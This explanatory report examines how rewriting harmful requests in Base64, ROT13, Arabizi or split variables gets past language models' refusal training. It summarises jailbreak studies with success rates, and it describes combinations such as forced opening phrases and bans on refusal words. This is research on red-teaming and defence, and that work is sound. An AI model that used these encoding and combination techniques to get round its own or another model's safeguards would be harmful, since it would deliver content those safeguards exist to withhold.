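# Decoding, translation and parsing as an attack surface in instruction-tuned language models

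## What the models learn and where safety training comes in

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, then train it further to answer questions and carry out instructions. The result is called an instruction-tuned model, and the familiar chatbots are examples. Developers also train most of these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and many add separate filters. To varying degrees, the models can also decode text written in formats meant for computers, undo simple ciphers, translate, and extract a message from a data file. When the refusals and filters don't cover a form of text that the model can read, a user may get an answer just by rewriting a request in that form. Researchers call an input that gets past a model's trained refusals a jailbreak.

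The best-known example comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused a plain-English request for help with a minor act of vandalism, but answered when the researchers sent the same request in Base64, a common way of writing computer data as letters and digits. One would expect a model that can read the Base64 version well enough to answer it to recognize it as a request it refuses in plain English.

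The effect persists in newer models. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) gave ten open models harmful requests in Arabic script and then in Arabizi, the Latin-letter spelling that many Arabic speakers use online. Llama-3.1-8B refused 91% of the requests in Arabic script but only 11.5% in Arabizi. Across the ten models, however, few of the lost refusals turned into answers, and most were replaced by text about something else.

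### From raw text to a model that refuses

A model processes text as tokens, which are chunks drawn from a set vocabulary, rather than as letters. A tokenizer, a small program that developers fix before training, cuts the text into these tokens. A common English word is often a single token, while a rare word or a random-looking string breaks into several short pieces. The Allen Institute for AI published all of the training data for its Olmo 3 family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of web pages that holds 36.5 trillion bytes and about 8.1 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.5 bytes per token. In plain English text, each letter, space or punctuation mark takes one byte.

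Pretraining comes next. The model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually followed becomes more probable. For a document with tokens x₁ to x_T, the procedure tries to make this sum small:

loss = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

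The formula treats prose, configuration files and foreign-language forum posts the same way. If a page shows an encoded string beside its decoded text, a model that can work out one from the other has a lower loss on that page, so models can learn decoding without anyone setting out to teach it.

Ettinger and colleagues used a pretraining mixture of 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. Web pages supply 76% of the tokens, academic PDFs about 14% and program code about 7%. The rest come from mathematical web pages, papers in the typesetting language LaTeX, and encyclopedias. The mixture is still narrower than the raw web because the developers dropped pages that a classifier did not identify as English and pages with too many symbols.

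A pretrained model continues text, so it might follow a question with five more questions. Instruction tuning trains it to do what a user asks, using prompts paired with good responses. Developers often follow this with preference tuning, in which the model learns either from pairs of responses, one better and one worse, or from reward scores given by a second model trained on such comparisons. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a typical pipeline that starts with large amounts of raw, low-quality internet text and moves on to small, high-quality sets of human-written material.

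Safety training uses the same method. The prompt asks for something harmful, and training rewards a refusal. Developers usually mix these examples with the rest of the training data, so the model learns to make a refusal the most probable response to certain kinds of request, and has no separate list of forbidden subjects to check against. Whether it also refuses a request that looks nothing like the training examples depends on how well it generalizes from them.

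Olmo 3's safety data is far smaller than its pretraining data. Of the 2,152,112 prompts in the main instruction-tuning set for its non-reasoning models, 110,295 (about 5%) come from three safety datasets. The preference-tuning set adds 26,671 safety prompts out of 259,922. Pretraining used about 35,000 documents for every safety prompt in the instruction-tuning set. This ratio is crude, because one good example of a refusal may change a model's behaviour more than thousands of web pages. The counts also do not show how many safety prompts arrive in an unusual form, and here the variety of prompts matters more than their number. Wei and colleagues argue that large models probably pick up Base64 in pretraining, while safety training probably contains nothing so unnatural, and they call the resulting gap mismatched generalization. They could not inspect the training data of the commercial models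 they tested, so for those models they inferred this from behaviour.

The last layer is a guard filter, a separate program or model that checks the main model's input, its output, or both. An input filter may be a simple search for certain words or a second language model with its own training. It can stop a request before the main model processes it, and an output filter can withhold an answer that the main model should not have written. NIST treats these filters as a supplementary protection. They can be attacked themselves, and they may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard.

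### Ways of rewriting a request

A transformation is any rule that turns one text into another, and the plaintext is the request in ordinary language before it is transformed. Four families of transformations are relevant here.

An encoding, such as Base64 or Morse code, is a public, reversible way to rewrite text that needs no key. Many older systems, including email, could carry only a limited set of characters, so engineers devised Base64 to send other data through them. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) sets out the internet standard. The encoder takes three bytes, or 24 bits (zeros and ones), at a time and splits them into four groups of six. Each group has 64 possible values, and each value stands for one character in a fixed table.

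The word "cat" makes a convenient example because it is exactly three bytes long. Computers store c, a and t as the numbers 99, 97 and 116, or 01100011, 01100001 and 01110100 in binary. Run together and cut every six places, the bits give:

| Six bits | Value | Character |
|---|---|---|
| 011000 | 24 | Y |
| 110110 | 54 | 2 |
| 000101 | 5 | F |
| 110100 | 52 | 0 |

So "cat" becomes "Y2F0". The first character depends only on the letter c, but the second takes two bits from c and four from a, so letters and characters do not match one to one. The encoding also depends on a word's position in the text. Adding a space before "cat" changes the encoding to "IGNhdA==", which shares no characters with "Y2F0" (the equals signs pad a last group of fewer than three bytes). A filter searching for an encoded word would therefore need several versions of it. Josefsson warns that base encoding hides information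 from the eye but gives no real confidentiality, and mentions users who have revealed a password by posting it in encoded form.

A cipher rewrites text by a rule or key that the reader must have or guess. ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, so "cat" becomes "png". Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying ROT13 twice restores the original. Each letter maps to one letter, which makes the rule far easier to state than Base64's. The output can still mislead, since "png" is also the name of an image format and a very common string on the web. Leetspeak, which is loosely related to ciphers, swaps letters for digits of similar shape, so "cat" becomes "c4t".

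Translation changes a text's language but is meant to preserve its meaning, as when "cat" becomes "gato" in Spanish. Transliteration changes only the script, as in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters and numerals. Neither can always be reversed exactly, because a sentence has many acceptable translations and Arabizi has no single standard spelling.

Parsing, the fourth family, means recovering a message from a structure. A user might define one variable as "c" and another as "at" and ask about the animal they spell when joined, or put a question in one of many fields in a data file. Every fragment is readable, but the message appears only when they are put together. Users can also stack transformations from different families, such as by applying Base64 to the output of ROT13, which turns "cat" into "cG5n".

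NIST divides the field a little differently, by the level at which the text is changed: special encodings, or changes to characters, words, or the whole prompt. That scheme puts ROT13 and Morse code in the same group. This report separates encodings, ciphers, translation and parsing according to what a reader has to do to recover the plaintext.

### What the user can do

A threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker's knowledge and powers. In the one that matters for most of this subject, both are limited. Wei and colleagues assume a person who can type into a chat window and read the replies, but cannot see the weights or the training data, change the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation) or edit earlier messages. The person can try repeatedly, adapting each attempt to the last reply. NIST calls this level of access query access,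 and an attack made with it a black-box attack.

Someone who has the weights of an open model can remove refusals by further training, without any need for ciphers. Many experiments still use open models because researchers can run them cheaply and examine their internals. The results are relevant to a user with only chat access as long as the test consists only of sending text to the model. Prompt injection is a different case, in which the instructions are in a web page or document that the model reads and the user may be the victim.

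### Not understood, refused or answered

Wei and colleagues sorted replies into refusals and on-topic answers, and labelled the rest unclear. The unclear replies included every case where the model failed to understand the rewritten request. This category was secondary in their work, but it can be the largest for smaller models.

Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, sent 300 harmful requests to each of five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, in plain text and in six altered forms. A judge model sorted the replies into harmful compliance, safe response, comprehension failure, and a small indeterminate class. The models complied with 22.87% of the plain-text requests, mostly because of one permissive model, Mistral 7B. When the requests were encoded in Base64, with an instruction to decode and follow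 them, compliance fell to 0.13%, safe responses fell from 76.87% to 32.93%, and comprehension failures rose to 65.6%.

The models mostly failed to understand the Base64 requests. Of the 343 requests that had drawn a harmful answer in plain text, 299 ended in comprehension failure once encoded, and none drew a harmful answer. The models often announced that they had decoded the message and then did an unrelated task. Mistral 7B, for example, answered an encoded request about computer crime with a recipe for tomato sauce. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the fall in harmful answers that Base64 made the models safer, or from the missing refusals that it broke their safety training. The 65.6% rate of comprehension failure may be somewhat high, since the judge chose that label more readily than a human annotator did on these prompts, but the pattern is too strong to be explained by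 that difference.

Some models cannot decode certain formats at all, so a request encoded that way cannot extract an answer from them. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that none of the models it tested could decode ROT13, and that Llama-3.1-8B could not decode Base64 either. Refusals also need careful interpretation, because a model may refuse harmless requests in an odd format just as often as harmful ones, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues found in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026).

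A model that gives an off-topic reply may still have been able to read the request. When Bin Safi switched requests from Arabic script to Arabizi, average refusals across the ten models fell from 93.2% to 25.4% and off-topic replies rose from 1.2% to 64.2%, while on-topic answers stayed near 5%. Under Maddula's rubric, most of those off-topic replies would count as comprehension failures. But Bin Safi also tested comprehension separately, by showing the models each Arabizi request with four similar candidate meanings and recording which one they rated most probable, so they could not refuse or go off topic. Qwen3-4B picked the right meaning 78.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing, but refused only 5% of the same requests when it had to reply to them. Picking a meaning from a list is easier than working one out unaided, and the score dropped to 56.5% when the options were in English. Still,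 the model could identify much of the meaning without using it in its reply. When Bin Safi told models to decode the request first and then answer their own decoding, refusals rose in eleven of the fifteen combinations of model and spelling she tried.

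## How language models decode text and carry out chained steps

Decoding mostly requires working letter by letter, but when a model receives a common word as a single token, the input doesn't show the word's spelling. The model has to learn spellings in pretraining, where the same word also appears capitalized, misspelled or joined to other words, and so splits into different tokens.

Large models spell words well. In *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each scored above 99% at spelling 1,000 single-token words. Smaller models vary more. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) tested four models of roughly 7 billion parameters on tokens from their own vocabularies. Llama 3 8B spelled 94% of its tokens perfectly, while Amber 6.7B managed only 59%.

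Each token enters a language model as a list of numbers called an embedding, which a stack of layers then transforms. Hiraoka and Inui also looked for spelling information inside the models by training small classifiers to predict a word's letters from its embedding. For the three models with large vocabularies, the classifiers got the first letter right more than 80% of the time and did worse on each later letter. Classifiers that used the output of the later layers could predict nearly all the letters. The models therefore seem to work out most of a word's spelling as they write it.

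Language models find it easier to spell a word in order than to answer questions about its letters. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on words of 4 to 10 letters. On average, the models counted a given letter's occurrences correctly 77% of the time, but gave the position of its first occurrence correctly only 44% of the time and that of its last only 32%. Accuracy at locating a letter fell as the token containing it got longer, although the correlation was weak. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but newer models that use tokens start with the same disadvantage.

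Encoded text is also difficult for a model because token boundaries may not match the boundaries of the encoding. Base64 works in groups of four characters, but a tokenizer may split the text after two or five. To decode it fluently, a model must learn what many different fragments mean in different positions. This takes many examples, which the training text contains for some formats but not others.

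### Common ciphers and likely sentences

The clearest evidence that frequency matters comes from shift ciphers, which move every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. All 25 follow equally simple rules, but people use some far more than others. Forum users write spoilers and puzzle hints in ROT13, the shift of 13, and tutorials favour the shift of 1 and the shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used. In C4, a large collection of web text, ROT13 is about 60 times as common as the shift of 2.

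McCoy and colleagues encoded 100 sentences from a news site with each of the 25 shifts. They told the models the shift, gave one worked example, and asked for the decoded sentence but not for the working. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, about half with a shift of 13 (ROT13), and less than 3% with any other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% of the ROT13 sentences and none of the others.

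How often each shift appears in C4 explains GPT-4's results much better than a learned general rule, which would make a shift of 2 about as easy as a shift of 1 or 3. The match is not perfect, since GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on ROT13, the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents from C4.

The answer matters as well as the cipher. In a second experiment, the researchers kept to ROT13 and varied how plausible the decoded sentence was. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary news sentences but only 13% of those made by swapping in improbable words and shuffling the order. Bayes' rule shows why this might happen:

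P(plaintext | ciphertext) ∝ P(ciphertext | plaintext) × P(plaintext)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate sentence fits the encoded text. With a known cipher, only one sentence fits, so this factor should determine the answer. If a model has learned the cipher only imperfectly, several candidates remain possible, and the second factor, how likely each sentence is as ordinary text, has a large influence. If the model has hardly learned the cipher at all, the second factor mostly determines the answer. For example, at a shift of 10, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. The unrelated answers that Maddula's small models gave to Base64 requests may have a similar cause.

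In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same group (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of these tests on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It decoded likely sentences about equally well at shifts of 12 and 13, although the shift of 12 is rare. On less likely sentences it still did better with the shift of 13 (ROT13), and it wrote far more hidden reasoning for the shift of 12. The extra reasoning made up for much of its lack of practice with the rarer cipher.

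### Later measurements

*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) measured decoding across a wider range of methods. The scores below are for harmless texts and combine exact matches with two measures of partial similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar (a shift cipher) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
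| Morse code | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Atbash (reversed alphabet) | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Vigenère (shift varies with a keyword) | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Bacon (five symbols for each letter) | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The models also scored about 0.07 on AES and RSA, modern encryption methods that nobody can read without the key, so a score that low amounts to failure. Maskey and colleagues conclude that models decode only the methods that occur in their pretraining data. The results do not establish this, because Bacon's cipher is rare but also makes a text nearly eight times as long in tokens, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of rarity from the effect of length. The o1 results also show that a model can decode a rare shift well when it has room to reason.

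Models still scored low on harder collections of ciphers at the time. On *CipherBank* (2025), which includes custom combinations and ciphers that rearrange letters, the best model scored 45.14, and reasoning models performed very differently from ordinary chat models.

Even the smaller commercial models now decode common encodings with few errors. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same 87 texts containing Base64 strings, and each model recovered at least 86 of the messages. With hexadecimal, which writes each byte as two digits or letters, each recovered at least 53 of 56. The scoring was slightly generous because it ignored capitals and punctuation, but these models still did far better than the small open models in Maddula's study, which failed to understand most Base64 requests.

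### Written and silent decoding

A model produces each token by running its input through its layers, a process called a forward pass. It can carry out only a limited number of successive steps in one pass. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so writing gives the model more steps and a place to keep interim results. This written working is called a chain of thought.

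A model can decode a question by writing out the working letter by letter, or by writing only the decoded question. It can also start answering immediately, but then it must recover at least the gist of the question inside the network before it writes the first word.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, compared how well GPT-4 decodes shift ciphers directly and one letter at a time. They encoded seven-letter strings, some words and some nonsense, that GPT-4's tokenizer splits into a three-letter and a four-letter token. To write the decoded string directly, GPT-4 had to work out several letters in a single pass, and at most shifts it never succeeded. When it wrote one letter at a time, its accuracy averaged 32%. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent puzzle that used numbers instead of letters, so it could easily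 do the arithmetic of shifting.

The pattern of errors suggests that GPT-4 was partly calculating and partly relying on memorisation. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then recovered towards 25, since going back 25 places is the same as going forward one. Accuracy jumped at 13, presumably because ROT13 is so common, although that shift should otherwise have been the hardest. Some mistakes came from shifting the right distance in the wrong direction.

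Prabhakar and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 needed the written letters or just the extra passes through the model. They told it to go through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, and in one version they asked it to think of the correct letter each time. Accuracy fell back to roughly the level of answering directly, so GPT-4 needed to write out the letters.

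### How many steps fit in silence

Newer models can do more without writing out intermediate steps, but most measurements of this involve facts rather than ciphers. In a typical test, the model must name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". It has to recall John Lennon, then Yoko Ono. Researchers call each of these steps a hop.

Correct answers to questions like this can overstate how well models combine facts silently. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models trained on pairs of invented facts could silently combine two facts that had appeared in the same training document or prompt, but not two they had learned separately. They could also do so when one of the two facts came from ordinary pretraining. A correct answer about Lennon might therefore depend partly on web pages that mention the song and the marriage together. *Do Large Language Models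 Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* describes a test that excludes questions whose starting subject and answer may have appeared together in training. The best models could silently combine 80% of the facts when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

The number of hops models can handle has since grown. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts*, Greenblatt asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in all 128 attempts. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and rejected any reply with visible reasoning.

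In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) lengthened a question one hop at a time. The shortest version asks the model to count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then give the chemical element with that atomic number. GPT-6 Astra got it right every time, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the capital farthest down the Danube, Astra scored 70% and Sol 0%. When it also described the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and Ulm as Einstein's birthplace, Astra fell to 20%. Subramani puts Astra's limit at four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol's at two or three. These are rough estimates from 24 hand-written prompts, most run 20 times per model. OpenAI also says in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model can solve problems in fewer written steps.

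In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial facts. They found that the number of layers needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, while the training data needed grew exponentially. Astra may have avoided some of these requirements through what Subramani calls looping, a design that reuses layers before the model writes a token, but this is only a hypothesis.

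Subramani gave both models one example of a cipher in which each pair of letters stands for the letter midway between them, then asked them to decode a second message without written working. Both scored 0% in 20 attempts. The models had to discover the rule and then apply it to every pair. With a familiar encoding, a model already knows the rule and can in principle decode many parts of the message at once, because one letter's decoding does not depend on the next. This would explain how a model can answer a Base64 question directly and still fail on a small puzzle. It also means that the number of factual hops a model can make without written working is a poor guide to which ciphers it can decode that way.

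### Small errors and likely words

Even a very accurate decoder can still make at least one mistake in a long message. If a model decodes each letter correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, it decodes a whole message of n letters correctly with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per letter, that probability is about 61% for 50 letters and 13% for 200. At 99.9% accuracy, it is 82% for 200 letters.

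Under the same assumptions, though, about 98.6% of 50-letter messages have at most two wrong letters, and most readers could still understand them. Real errors are also not independent. A model that shifts in the wrong direction may get a whole run of letters wrong, so for the same average accuracy, more messages are perfect and the rest contain more errors.

The same preference for likely text that causes trouble with unlikely sentences can also help models repair mistakes. For example, a model might decode "the cat sat on the" and then read the last word as "mct". Based on the letters alone, "mct" might be 10 times as likely as "mat". But if the rest of the sentence makes "mat" a million times as likely as "mct", then "mat" is still 100,000 times as likely overall.

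In experiments by Prabhakar and colleagues, GPT-4 often reached the right answer despite mistakes in its letter-by-letter decoding when the answer was a common word. For 100 common words in ROT13, its working contained a mistake in 84 cases, but it still gave the right final word in 55 of them. It may have recognized some of these from memory, since ROT13 is so familiar. With a shift of 4, which is much rarer, it gave the right word in 34 of the 74 cases with mistakes. For nonsense strings at the same shift, it did so in only 1 of 79. It also gave the wrong final answer for 14 of the 21 nonsense strings it had decoded correctly letter by letter.

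The repair can therefore remove something the writer meant. McCoy and colleagues encoded a sentence about people building a bridge of their "owl", and GPT-4 returned "own". Current models do this too. Tailor and colleagues changed a single character in each of 58 encoded messages that Gemini 3.5 Flash had already read correctly. The model returned the original message 44 times and the altered one 4 times. When they replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. This shows that the model was using the encoded text, but usually replaced a small change with the more familiar reading. Names, quantities, passwords and web addresses are most at risk, because they are hard to guess from ordinary language and a wrong one can look plausible.

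### Decoding, answering and encoding again

A user may also want the reply encoded. For example, someone might ask for the capital of France in ROT13 and expect "Cnevf", which is "Paris". The model must then understand the question, answer it and encode the answer. If these steps succeed independently, the chance that all three work is the product of their separate chances. Suppose the model understands the question 95% of the time, answers correctly 90% of the time, and encodes each letter with 99% accuracy. It would then get a five-letter answer fully right about 81% of the time, but a 200-letter answer only about 11% of the time.

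Encoding was the least reliable step in the older experiments. GPT-4 decoded 51% of likely sentences from ROT13 but encoded only 21% of them into it. It also converted 83% of likely sentences from Pig Latin into English, but only 39% from English into Pig Latin, a children's word game that moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay". This makes sense if the model corrects many of its decoding errors by favoring likely words. Correctly encoded text looks like gibberish, so knowing English gives the model little help in predicting the next letter.

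The person who decodes the reply can correct some of its errors. A wrong letter in ROT13 affects only that letter. In Base64, a wrong character can spoil one or two letters, and a missing one garbles everything after it. Errors at the first stage are harder to catch, because a model that has misread the question may still write a fluent answer to a different one.

A model with access to software can avoid most of these slips by letting a program do the decoding. The model then only has to recognize the format and choose the right program. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a set of tasks for testing when models need tools. Short Morse messages and ROT13 count as easy, other shifts as medium, and invented alphabets as hard. The paper also treats long sequences of list operations as something models cannot reliably do unaided, even when they know every rule.

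### Why developers keep the ability

People have many ordinary reasons to want text decoded. A programmer who is debugging may find Base64 in a log file, or a web address in which "%20" stands for a space. Someone cleaning a customer list may need to turn "cafÃ©" back into "café" after a program misread the characters. Teachers use shift ciphers to introduce cryptography, and a translator may have to make sense of Arabizi messages before translating them into English.

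Security analysts also need to decode text, because malicious scripts often hide addresses and commands by encoding them, reversing them or splitting them into pieces. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026) tests how well models can extract this information for defenders. In some versions, the models have tools for Base64, hexadecimal, ROT ciphers and joining split strings, and their instructions forbid guessing at decodings. The rule is sensible because models readily replace an unusual string with a likely one, which could lead a defender to block the wrong address.

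The ability to decode text would also be hard to remove. Models learn it from the same code, forum posts and multilingual pages that make them useful for other work, and a reasoning model without it could still follow a decoding rule that the user explains. Developers even have a reason to strengthen it. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that adding spelling information to token embeddings improved models of several sizes on standard benchmarks, most of which have no obvious connection to spelling.

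## Why refusal training does not carry over to encoded requests

If a model can decode a request, it should ideally refuse whenever it would refuse the decoded text, but often it doesn't. Wei and colleagues proposed the usual explanation, which is that safety training has two weaknesses. One is mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. The other is competing objectives, in which a prompt brings the model's instruction-following training into conflict with its refusal training. Some encoded requests exploit both, so it can be hard to tell how much each contributes.

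### Two ways for a refusal to fail

Competing objectives can defeat a refusal even in plain English, as Wei and colleagues showed with a set of prompts. One told the model to begin with an enthusiastic phrase that a refusal would be unlikely to follow. GPT-4 then answered 22% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 6% when the required opening was "Hello!". Another prompt banned words that refusals usually contain, and GPT-4 answered 25%. It answered none when a reversed version of that prompt invited apologies and disclaimers.

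Wei and colleagues argue that the conflict is part of the training objective itself. They point to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on whose method GPT-4 builds. Its training rewards responses that people prefer, but penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Leaving out a further term that preserves its skill at predicting ordinary text, the procedure tries to make this quantity large for each prompt:

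average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ earlier model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities for possible replies differ from the earlier model's, and β sets the size of the penalty. If training finds the best possible balance, the result for any two replies is simple:

odds of refusing after training = odds before training × exp(Δ / β)

Here Δ is the reward for refusing minus the reward for answering. Suppose Δ/β is 10, which multiplies the odds of refusal by about 22,000. If the earlier model refused once for every 100 times it answered, the new one refuses about 220 times for every answer. But suppose the prompt requires the response to begin in a way that makes the earlier model refuse only once per million answers. With the same reward, the new model answers about 45 times for every refusal. Safety training multiplies the odds of refusal by the same factor in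 both cases, but in the second they start 10,000 times lower.

The formula also helps explain mismatched generalization. Training computes rewards only for the prompts in its data, so if none of them is in Base64, the objective does not directly determine the multiplier for a Base64 request. The multiplier could stay near 22,000 if the model treats the request like its plaintext, or it could be 1 if safety training has had no effect on that request.

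Besides encodings, Wei and colleagues list synonyms, unusual output formats, and several unrelated requests in a row as ways to reach inputs that refusal training does not cover. Developers had reported that safety training in English carried over to other languages, but Wei and colleagues warned, based on their Base64 results, against expecting it to carry over much further.

### The 2023 experiments

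Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 in April and May 2023. All three models are now obsolete, so their scores do not indicate how often a current model would answer an encoded request. The comparisons between versions of the same prompt are still useful because they help to separate the possible causes.

The main set had 32 harmful requests. Half came from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, and the researchers adapted the rest from Anthropic's red-teaming data, which records deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. The developers had used such examples to guide safety training, so these requests should have been among those the models were most likely to refuse. The researchers presented each request in up to 30 forms, including the original.

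They also had GPT-4 write a larger set of requests, and kept the 317 that neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 would answer in plain form. To check that their results weren't specific to the first 32 requests, they did not look at this set until they had collected the data. However, they used it to test only the three most successful methods, which did not include Base64 on its own.

The researchers labelled every reply by hand, since many were encoded or garbled. A reply counted as an answer if it was harmful and on topic, whether or not it was accurate. The table gives the shares for Base64. The remaining replies were unclear.

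| Form of the prompt | GPT-4 answered | GPT-4 refused | Claude v1.3 answered | Claude v1.3 refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, ordinary reply | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Encoded request, encoded reply | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Encoded request, ordinary reply | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Plain request, encoded reply | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Encoded request with no instructions | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.94 |

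The full Base64 prompt, which encoded the request and asked for an encoded reply, got answers to 11 of the 32 requests from GPT-4 and 12 from Claude v1.3. Encoding only the request got 3 and 0, and encoding only the reply got 2 and 1. Wei and colleagues conclude that encoding the request matters more than encoding the reply, but these results cannot support that, because the two methods differ by only one request on each model, and in opposite directions. The results do support their other conclusion, that the combination is much more effective than either part.

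A plausible reason is that a model can start refusing either when it recognizes a harmful request as it reads or when it recognizes one in the text it has already written. In one example from Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 received an encoded request and was free to reply in English. It wrote out the decoded request and then refused. By then, its context contained the request in plaintext, the same form as the requests in its safety training. Bin Safi found that telling models to decode a request first usually increased refusals, which fits this explanation.

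An encoded reply makes this second chance to refuse less likely. The model does not need to restate the request in English, and a refusal in Base64 does not start with the words that open refusals in training. Wei and colleagues similarly conclude that the partly written reply guides refusal, and they compare the effect to that of a required opening phrase. When only the reply is encoded, the request is still in plain text, and both models refused 94% of the time.

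This also means that the full Base64 prompt is a poor test of mismatched generalization alone. It tells the model to reply in Base64, so refusing in ordinary English would break an instruction, which is a case of competing objectives. A cleaner test is to encode the request but let the model reply normally. GPT-4 still refused 88% of these requests and Claude v1.3 refused 97%, so refusal mostly did carry over to Base64 in this setting, even in 2023.

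Some of those refusals might have been reactions to the encoding itself. Wei and colleagues included one harmless question, about a unicorn, to check for this. Both models answered it when only the question was encoded, but one question is too few to rule out the possibility. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that studies of encoded attacks generally leave out harmless requests. Claude v1.3 failed the unicorn question under the full Base64 prompt, although it gave harmful answers to 12 other requests in the same form.

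The two weaknesses had a larger effect together. When the researchers combined Base64 with a required opening phrase and a ban on refusal words, GPT-4 answered 56% of the 32 requests and Claude v1.3 answered 66%. Two more elaborate combinations got answers to 86% to 93% of the 317 held-out requests, depending on the model. Claude v1.3 had answered none of the 32 requests when the prompt only required an opening phrase, so a method that failed alone could still be part of a successful combination.

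### Too weak to be vulnerable

Models often gave unclear replies to requests in ROT13, which they could only partly read. GPT-4 answered 16% of these requests, refused 22%, and gave unclear replies to the other 62%. Claude v1.3 gave unclear replies to 91%. The prompt told the models not to write out the decoded message, so they had to decode it silently, which GPT-4 does badly with shift ciphers. In one published example, a model misread a request about unlicensed guns and recommended websites for fonts.

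Excluding unclear replies, GPT-4 answered 5 requests with the ROT13 prompt and refused 7. This is a higher rate of answering than with the full Base64 prompt, but fewer answers in total. The sample of 12 replies is too small to conclude that ROT13 weakened refusal more, and the two prompts differ in more than the cipher. Still, the result shows why a low rate of harmful answers can hide a weakness that appears when the model learns to decode better.

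GPT-3.5 Turbo was even weaker at following Base64 requests. With the full Base64 prompt, 91% of its replies were unclear and only 3% were harmful answers, the same share as for plain requests. It also failed the unicorn question in every Base64 version. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model resisted the attack because it couldn't follow the encoded instructions. It was no better than GPT-4 at refusing overall. One popular role-play prompt got harmful answers to 97% of requests from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% from GPT-4.

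A refusal does not prove that a model understood the request. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 53% of encoded requests when it could reply in English. It may have recognized a few suspicious words or refused because the text looked odd. Neither hand labels nor the model's failure on one harmless question can show which explanation is right.

### Scale and safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues argue more broadly that making models larger will not fix the problem by itself. Their main evidence is the contrast between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A larger model trained on more text can read more formats, and if its safety training stays the same, refusal may fail in each new format. They also argue that competing objectives result from the training objective, so a larger model with the same objective has the same conflict. They suggest that developers may have to bring human values into pretraining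 instead of adding them afterwards.

They also warn that the number of possible attacks grows quickly because users can combine transformations. With 10 transformations, there are 10 ways to apply one, 100 ways to apply two in order, and 1,000 ways to apply three, or 1,110 in all. A few of these cancel out, such as applying ROT13 twice. Developers cannot train on every combination, so refusal has to generalize to the ones left out. The count overstates the danger for any particular model, however, because a combination the model can't decode will not get a useful answer.

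As a remedy, Wei and colleagues propose safety-capability parity, meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot recognize a harmful request written in it, and neither can a person labeling training data without tools to decode it. They expect the gap between models and their safeguards to widen as models learn subtler ways to write, including steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text.

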